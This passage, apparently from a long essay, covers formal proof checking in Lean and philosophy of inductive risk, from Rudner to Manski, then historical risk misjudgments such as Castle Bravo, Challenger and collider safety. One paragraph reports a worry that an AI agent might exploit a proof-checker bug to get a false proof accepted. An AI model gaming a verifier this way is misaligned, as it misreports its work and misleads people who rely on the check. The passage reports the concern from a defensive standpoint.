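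Running programs would not have helped either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the method brings no practical gain on any input that a computer could hold.

### What fell with it

Researchers cared about ETH mainly because so much followed from it. Suppose we want to find *k* people in a crowd of *n* who all know one another. Trying every group takes about *n*^*k* steps. Computer scientists had proved that if ETH is true, no method can do much better, meaning that the exponent must grow in proportion to *k*. They showed how to turn a much faster method for this problem into one that solves 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

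That proof is as valid as it was before October, but it established an "if… then", and the "if" part has turned out to be false. We have lost a reason to believe that the crowd problem is hard, though it may still be. As Computational Complexity points out, the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false. Mathematicians now have to settle each one separately. The new method also does not help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. We still do not know whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

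Stating the assumption openly limited the damage, because a theorem that begins "if ETH is true" still holds when ETH fails. By contrast, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released on 6 October, with results on 372 problems, included two that took a construction as established. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated that construction and an argument in a third manuscript, so OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October.

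### What a proof checker does

Most mathematicians cannot check everything they rely on. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says that he assumes a new proof is wrong until it convinces him. Yet he has given up on fully understanding some of the best-known results in his own field and instead trusts their authors and other readers. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, as a way to get around it.

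A mathematician who uses Lean writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and programs called tactics can fill in many of the steps. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the result is a complete proof object, which people can export and check separately. A small program called the kernel checks this object against fixed rules of logic, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Lean would have stopped Kempe at his second swap by requiring a proof that it was still safe after the first. A sign error would also have stopped the proof if a step depended on the sign.

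Lean also exposes gaps that do no lasting harm. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) cites a well-known proof about algorithms that use random numbers. One step needs *n*^*k* / 2^*n* to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. If *k* is 3, this fails for every length from 2 to 9. People writing proofs on paper pass over such short inputs because a program can store the answers for them, but Lean requires a separate argument. Proving obvious facts in Lean can also take a lot of work.

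Even leading mathematicians can want a computer to check their proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one of his own theorems and still had a small doubt about it in 2020. He challenged others to formalise the proof, and a team finished doing so in Lean in 2022.

### Checking the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very good at finding them, and refers to two rounds of kernel bugs in August 2026. Lean, which de Moura created, now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has been proved consistent, meaning it will never accept a contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the software that translates it into machine code. The developers therefore wrote another version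 in a different programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both.

In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and people rushed to check it with the proof checker con-leche. Breitner (2026) describes this in *Riemann con leche* and explains that he created the checker because he worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

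Agrippa's demand for further justification applies to con-leche too. The official Lean kernel checked its consistency proof, which assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so every such chain of proofs ends in an assumption. Anyone who agrees with Quine that even the laws of logic are open to revision can also question the kernel's rules. But these doubts are very remote. Mathematicians have worked with set theory for over a century, and agreement among several independently written checkers adds support, as agreement among witnesses did for Boyle's experiments, provided the checkers have not copied one another's mistakes. A theorem that has passed such checks is much less likely to be wrong than one that only a few careful referees have read.

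### Whether the theorem is the one we wanted

No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* does not equal *c*^*n*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

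If a mistake in a definition made a theorem false, Lean would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "map" to include only maps with four regions or fewer, Lean would accept a short proof of the four-colour theorem, and the proof would be correct for that definition. Such a mistake can protect a claim from counterexamples without anyone noticing, whereas the people who declared that a picture frame was not a polyhedron did so deliberately.

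Sometimes the code and the paper prove different things. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. For ETH, Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended one and found that they matched, except that the formal one has a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

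Such a comparison can be hard. A company called Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would be missing a real one, so the claim that it is complete would be false and could not be proved. But the proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad, since extra entries do not make a list incomplete.

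People can also test a definition by proving familiar facts from it. The Monster, the largest sporadic group, has about 8 × 10^53 elements, and a definition that gave any other number would be wrong. Popper thought scientists should test theories in this way, and the method has the same limit in mathematics, because a wrong definition may pass every test anyone thinks of.

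## Acting on hypotheses that may be false: from Rudner in 1953 to today

Once several independent checkers have accepted a proof, mathematicians can use the theorem without worrying much about error. Engineers, doctors and regulators rarely have support that strong for the claims they act on, so they have to decide how much support is enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision is partly ethical and that scientists make it as part of their work.

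Other philosophers had already argued that values enter science because scientists choose which problems to study and have ordinary human biases. Rudner found these arguments weak, because choosing a problem comes before the research and careful scientists try to keep their biases out. His own argument concerns the research itself:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
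3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make ethical judgments.

We should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

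### How sure is sure enough

The fourth step can be made exact. Suppose that accepting a hypothesis costs *a* if it is false, that rejecting it costs *b* if it is true, and that a correct decision costs nothing. For someone with credence *p* in the hypothesis, the expected cost of accepting it is (1 − *p*)*a*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is *pb*. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which means *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

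If the two mistakes are equally serious, the threshold is 50%. After 300 clean bolts, the inspector was 95.1% confident that the defect rate was no higher than 1%. If the bolts are for bookshelves, and shipping a bad batch is three times as serious as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%, and she should ship. If the bolts are for aircraft, and shipping a bad batch is 9,999 times as serious as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 99.99%, and she should keep testing. She would need 916 clean bolts in a row to reach it. With 300, she can justify shipping only if shipping a bad batch is less than about 19.6 times as serious as scrapping a good one.

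This simplifies the problem, because a batch with 30% defects would do far more harm than one with 1.1%. A fuller calculation would assign each defect rate its own level of harm but work in the same way.

The threshold can also be very low. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) applied this kind of reasoning to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says we should inquire even if we cannot be confident of gaining knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, inquiry is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 1,001.

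### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Richard Jeffrey agreed that decisions should depend on how bad an error would be, but concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined that tests had made it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contained no active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so a scientist who must either accept or reject it will let down either the doctor or the vet. She can't solve the problem by always using the strictest standard, since that would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The difficulty is worse for scientific laws, because people will use them in decisions that nobody can foresee.

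Jeffrey therefore thought that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave each user to apply her own threshold. The bolt inspector could send the figure of 95.1% to both the furniture maker, who would buy the bolts, and the aircraft company, which would not.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 95.1% is accepting another hypothesis, that this probability is correct, and must again judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others.

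Jeffrey seems right about credences. A person can be 95.1% confident of something, and bet accordingly, without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. But a published credence depends on a starting point, and the inspector's 95.1% depends on the even spread of credence she started with. Suppose instead that she knows the rate is either 0.5% or 1.5%, and that only one batch in ten has had the lower rate. Then 300 clean bolts raise her credence that the batch is good from 10% to about 70%, and even the furniture maker should refuse it. She could avoid choosing a starting point by reporting only that a clean sample is about 21 times as likely from a 0.5% batch as from a 1.5% batch. Buyers would then have to supply their own priors, and few of them are better placed to choose them than she is.

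Jeffrey admitted that his view needs an adequate theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that it does not resemble ordinary science. For example, physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

### Choices made before there is a probability

Douglas (2000) revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* by applying it to earlier stages of research. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers first have to choose a significance level, and a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms are likely to lead to unnecessary regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects are likely to lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Testing more animals would reduce both kinds of error,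 but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Researchers then have to decide what they are seeing. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rat livers from the study at least three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and reported a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts who examined the slides in 1990 could not agree on how to classify them and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxins after this count.

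Hiding which rats had received dioxin could not completely prevent bias, as it normally would, because the pathologists recognised other signs of poisoning in the livers of rats on the two higher doses. Douglas argues that someone who has to classify a borderline slide in these circumstances, and can foresee the effects of an error, ought to consider those effects.

Finally, researchers have to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats. This might mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, but each group had only 50 rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would have no extra cases about 60% of the time.

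Douglas thinks that values help to decide how much evidence to require, but not what the evidence supports, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Her argument is a difficulty for Jeffrey, because a regulator who receives only a final probability cannot correct for decisions the pathologists made in classifying slides. But the pathologists could have reported how many slides were clearly cancerous and how many were borderline.

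### How far hedging can go

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, generalises this reply. He agrees with Rudner and Douglas that scientists who must give plain answers under uncertainty cannot avoid value judgments, but denies that they must give plain answers. They can report a range, run several models, say what follows at each significance level, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require scientists to give a probability. He wants elected politicians, rather than experts, to decide which risks a society should take.

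Douglas has argued, against this kind of proposal, that a statement of uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, so scientists still have to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic". In the extreme case, they can say they do not know what a policy would do. He accepts that even "coal burns" is fallible, but thinks the remaining doubt has no bearing on any practical decision.

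This is a good reply to the charge that value judgments are unavoidable in principle. But, as Popper pointed out, the safest claims are the least informative. Scientists who advise governments have to stop hedging somewhere, and where they should stop depends partly on what the government needs to know. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot avoid value judgments whatever form their advice takes. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends hedging more narrowly, for cases where the plain claim depends on standards that are not widely shared.

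Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that inductive risk poses no problem for science beyond fallibilism itself. They say social values cannot settle a question that the evidence leaves open, and that using them to try would end scientific debates too early. They also point out that a significance test is only one step towards accepting a theory. They are right that the consequences of an error do not make a hypothesis any more or less probable. But the regulator still has to set a dioxin limit while the question is open, and will rely on scientists' judgments about borderline slides to do so.

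### The IPCC's scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses something like Jeffrey's proposal. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines terms for ranges of probability. The last column below shows what the threshold formula implies for someone who knows only that the probability is in the stated range.

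| Term | Probability | Accepting is justified if a false acceptance costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 99 times a false rejection |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 9 times |
| Likely | 66–100% | about twice |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | about half |

"Unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The furniture maker, whose threshold is 75%, could not tell from the word "likely" whether to buy the bolts. "Virtually certain" would not be enough for the aircraft company, which needs 99.99%. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer authors to give the actual range or distribution when they can. They also ask for information about improbable outcomes that would do great or irreversible harm.

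When IPCC authors cannot give a probability, as is often the case, they use a separate scale of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret these terms as probabilities. The IPCC had earlier tried defining them that way. According to its *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

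This test only partly supports Jeffrey's proposal. Governments do receive probabilities to which they can apply their own thresholds. But the guidance tells authors to assign a probability to an outcome only when their confidence is high or very high, so they must first judge whether the evidence for the probability is good enough, much as Rudner said. It also lets them state overwhelmingly supported findings as plain facts, which looks like acceptance, and warns that they can word a finding to minimise either false alarms or missed effects. Betz reads the same guidance as support for hedging, since it tells authors who understand a process poorly to say so.

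The system is also hard to use consistently. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that the Fifth Assessment Report applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between the system's scales remain unclear. It also finds that later reports continued a trend towards using more confidence terms, which don't give a decision-maker a probability to put into the threshold formula. Eric Winsberg has argued that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities that scientists derive from climate models. Wendy Parker thinks he exaggerates this influence, but does not claim to have refuted him.

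### Whether stakes affect knowledge

Rudner wrote about accepting hypotheses, and some philosophers have made a similar claim about knowing them. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, in work from 2002 and 2009, and Jason Stanley, in a book of 2005, argued that whether someone knows a thing can depend on what is at stake for her. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment. One argument for it starts from fallibilism:

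1. If someone knows something, she is entitled to rely on it when deciding what to do.
2. A person can know something although there is some chance that she is wrong.
3. If the stakes rise far enough, she is no longer entitled to rely on it, even though her evidence has not changed.
4. So if the stakes rise far enough, she no longer knows it.

Suppose the batch is good and 95.1% is enough for knowledge in ordinary cases. On this view, the furniture maker who reads the inspector's report knows that the defect rate is no higher than 1%, but the aircraft company's engineer, who reads the same report, does not. The view helps fallibilists explain how much support knowledge requires, which otherwise seems arbitrary. It also fits some of the ways people talk. The engineer might well say, "I don't know that these are safe, so I'd better test more."

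Critics find the consequences hard to believe. The inspector could lose her knowledge about the bolts simply by becoming responsible for the aircraft. Many reject the first premise. Jessica Brown gives the example of a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and checks the notes before removing the diseased kidney. The surgeon knows that it is the left one, but she should check anyway because a mistake would be so terrible. Infallibilists can instead reject the second premise and say that neither the furniture maker nor the engineer knows.

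We lose little by giving up the first premise, because we can work out when to act without mentioning knowledge. The furniture maker should buy and the engineer should not, because 95.1% lies between their thresholds. This holds whether or not either of them knows that the batch is good.

### Keeping every theory that fits

The threshold formula requires a credence, and sometimes people have no good basis for one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the American economist Charles Manski (2026) recommends keeping every theory that is consistent with the data and with well-supported assumptions, and choosing an action in light of them all. He objects to the common practice of picking the simplest one, because he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and no account of why choosing one would lead to better decisions.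 He also says that philosophers who discuss inductive risk have wrongly assumed that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey had denied that assumption in 1956, but his alternative needed probabilities, which Manski's does not.

Manski's method relies on partial identification. Data and assumptions partially identify a quantity if they narrow it to a range that even unlimited data of the same kind would not reduce to a single value. Suppose 5% of the bolts are too greasy for the inspector's gauge to read, and all the others pass. The defect rate could then be anything from 0 to 5%, depending on how many of the greasy bolts are defective. Testing a million more bolts would not narrow this range, because 5% of those would be greasy too.

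In general, let *s* be the share of cases we can observe and *q* the rate among them. If we know nothing about the unobserved cases, the overall rate lies between two limits:

*qs* ≤ overall rate ≤ *qs* + (1 − *s*)

Researchers often get a single figure by assuming that the missing cases are like the observed ones. On that assumption, the inspector would conclude that the defect rate is zero. But greasy bolts may come from a leaking machine that also damages them, and her readings are no evidence either way. Cleaning and testing a few greasy bolts would help far more than a larger sample.

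Medical records have the same gap, because nobody sees how patients would have done on a treatment they did not receive. Manski's example has three clinicians, whose records put the survival rate under a treatment between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. The formula gives these ranges if, for example, the records were as follows:

| Clinician | Patients given the treatment | Survivors among them | Possible survival rate if all had received it |
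|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 57% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 to 1 |

If we assume the treatment would work equally well for all three groups of patients, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The third clinician's range sets the lower limit and the second's sets the upper limit. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but it doesn't narrow this result any further.

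The result is only as credible as the assumption. If the third clinician sees younger patients, the treatment may work better for them, and the true rate for the second clinician's patients could be as low as 0.2. Ranges that did not overlap would refute such an assumption by showing that the groups differ, but overlapping ranges do not confirm it. Manski calls the general problem the "law of decreasing credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions give more definite but less trustworthy conclusions.

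### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a health service must choose between two treatments. Treatment A's success rate is between 0.5 and 0.6, and treatment B's is between 0.3 and 0.9. Either could be better, and nobody has a good basis for saying how likely each is to be better. Manski considers two rules for such cases.

The maximin rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. At worst, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 30%, so the maximin choice is A.

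The minimax-regret rule is to compare each action with what would have been best. Regret is the difference between the result of an action and the best result available in the state of the world that turns out to be actual. Choosing A leads to the most regret if A's rate is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, a loss of 0.4. Choosing B leads to the most regret if A's rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.3, a loss of 0.3. Minimax regret therefore selects B. In general it selects B if

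U_B − L_A > U_A − L_B

where U and L are the upper and lower limits for each treatment. (Manski's paper misprints this condition.)

The health service could also divide its patients between A and B. If it gives B to a share *d* of them, its regret is at most 0.4(1 − *d*) if B turns out better and at most 0.3*d* if A does. Raising *d* reduces the first amount and increases the second, so the maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at *d* = 4/7, or about 57%.

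| Policy | Worst success rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B for everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B for 57%, A for 43% | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Dividing the patients between the treatments limits the damage from either mistake. If the service assigns them at random, it will also learn which treatment is better. But some people will object to treating similar patients differently, and many decisions, such as whether an airline should fit a particular wing, cannot be divided.

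Both rules have known faults. Jeffrey thought that maximin assumes a hostile world. If A's rate were certain to lie between 0.31 and 0.32, maximin would still require choosing A over B, which might succeed 90% of the time. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when.

Minimax regret can change its choice between two treatments when a third that it would not choose is added. If treatment C is added, with a success rate anywhere between 0 and 0.95, the largest regret becomes 0.45 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.9 for C. The rule then switches from B to A, although nothing about A or B has changed. Someone willing to spread her credence evenly over each range would avoid this problem, because she would expect success rates of 0.55 for A and 0.6 for B whether or not C was available. But the even spread would be her own assumption, and Manski's method is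 meant for people who do not find such assumptions credible.

The same approach works with samples, as the statistician Abraham Wald showed. Regret then equals the chance that a rule leads to the wrong decision, multiplied by the cost of that mistake. Suppose that a batch has either 0.5% or 1.5% defects, and that shipping the worse kind costs 3 while scrapping the better kind costs 1. The inspector can compare three rules for a sample of 300:

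| Ship if the sample contains | Chance of shipping a 1.5% batch | Regret | Chance of scrapping a 0.5% batch | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defects | 1% | 0.03 | 78% | 0.78 |
| at most one | 6% | 0.18 | 44% | 0.44 |
| at most two | 17% | 0.51 | 19% | 0.19 |

She minimizes her largest regret by allowing one defect in the sample. Insisting on none would mean scrapping most good batches. Manski makes a similar complaint about clinical trials, where researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is. These figures don't reflect how much patients would lose from each mistake. For example, a 5% chance of losing 0.5 is worse than a 20% chance of losing 0.1.

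Climate policy is a harder case, because several dozen groups run different models and nobody has shown which is best. Most studies combine the models' projections into one. Manski and two colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct. They looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the models, counting both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

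Manski acknowledges that his approach can show only that a policy is a reasonable choice, not that it is the best one. He also concedes that it covers only possibilities that someone has listed, so it does not address Stanford's concern about theories nobody has thought of. An omission can change the decision. If an overlooked side effect meant that B's true success rate could be as low as 0.1, the largest regret from choosing B would be 0.5 instead of 0.3, and minimax regret would select A.

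## High-stakes technical decisions when the analysis itself may be wrong, 1954 to 2026

Manski's health service would switch treatments if it learned of a side effect its analysts had overlooked. Oversights matter most when analysts conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely, because the chance that they made a mistake may be far greater than the risk they calculated.

### The Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the bomb's planners expected about 6 megatons, but it released 15, a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands, and the US evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one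 of whom died that September.

The exact reason for the miscalculation is still classified. Brookings blames the lithium in the fuel, only 40% of which was the isotope lithium-6. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that the designers understood the relevant nuclear theory but left the breakup of the other isotope, lithium-7, out of their model. That breakup turned out to supply most of the energy.

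The yield of the Castle Bravo test was less of a surprise than people often suppose. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo* that the designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons and sent it to the test's scientific leaders eleven days beforehand. The rule was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, used his own, higher limit to decide how far away aircraft should be, which may have saved lives.

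The planners also made a mistake about fallout. They expected dangerous fallout to stay within a 30-degree sector stretching 500 miles from the site, and required that sector to contain no inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. A later 7-megaton test made a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, and Bravo's cloud also carried reef debris, which falls quickly. A generous allowance for the size of the explosion did not protect against an error about where the fallout would land.

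### One in 100,000

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

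The best evidence of how often the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters might fail was the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed (about 1 in 25). Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

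NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of at least two losses was about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and officials treated this as evidence of safety. But if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the shuttle would still get through 24 flights 79% of the time. Someone who began by thinking this estimate and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 equally likely should have become only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. A loss is much stronger evidence, because on any given flight it is a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure.

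Officials also explained away warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stands.

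NASA's rules for the main engines weakened in a similar way. Originally, sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time NASA would certify. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time after which inspectors had found cracks, instead of half that time. It then counted only a complete fracture as a failure. Redefining failure protected the engines' record, much as declaring that a picture frame was not a polyhedron protected Euler's formula from a counterexample.

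### Error bars that were too small

Physicists who measure constants of nature don't work to a launch schedule, and they publish a margin of error with each result. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, examined past measurements and recommended values and found that these margins were consistently too small. In 1941, for example, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his margin.

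Taking more readings reduces random error but cannot remove a fault that shifts every reading the same way, as a miscalibrated gauge would. Physicists have to judge how large such a fault might be, and the record suggests they tend to underestimate it.

Underestimating error matters most for claims that something is extremely improbable. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when a result is five standard deviations from what known physics predicts, a rule they adopted after many weaker results failed to hold up. Chance would produce such a result about once in 3.5 million trials. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the result is only 2.5 standard deviations away, and chance would produce it about once in 160 trials.

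### The risk that the argument is flawed

A safety analyst who puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion has worked out how likely the disaster is if her argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then, by the rules of probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

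Suppose we think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. If the disaster did happen, the cause would almost certainly be something the analyst had got wrong, and not the one-in-a-billion event she described.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an analysis is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. They also cite evidence that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the staff know that lives may depend on the doses.

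"Probing the Improbable" (2010) divides the possible flaws in a risk analysis into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave out something that the theory covers, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb assumed that lithium-7 would not add to the explosion. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If an analyst is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculation, she should be only about 97.9% sure of the whole argument.

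A flaw in the analysis could just as easily mean that a moderate risk is lower than stated. But if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower. The correction matters little if the stated risk is already large. With the same two guesses, a stated risk of 10% becomes 9.99%.

The paper's own argument may be flawed too, as its authors acknowledge. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take the one in a billion at face value, the risk is still

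0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is a hundred times the stated figure.

Analysts can reduce the risk they add for a possibly flawed argument by finding a second argument that does not rely on the first. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If they still guess a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster in that case, the added risk falls to one in a billion. Two arguments that rely on the same theory are not independent, so this calculation does not apply to them.

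### The safety of particle colliders

Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider in 2000, they considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Their main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. One analysis based on this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year.

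Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the stated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a greater danger.

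Critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which would hold even if the previous ones failed. Physicists have several theoretical reasons to expect such black holes to evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

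According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, since nobody can be that sure that a long argument in physics is correct.

Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, without counting later generations. If society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified so low a figure, and that CERN should do more work before relying on the safety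 report.

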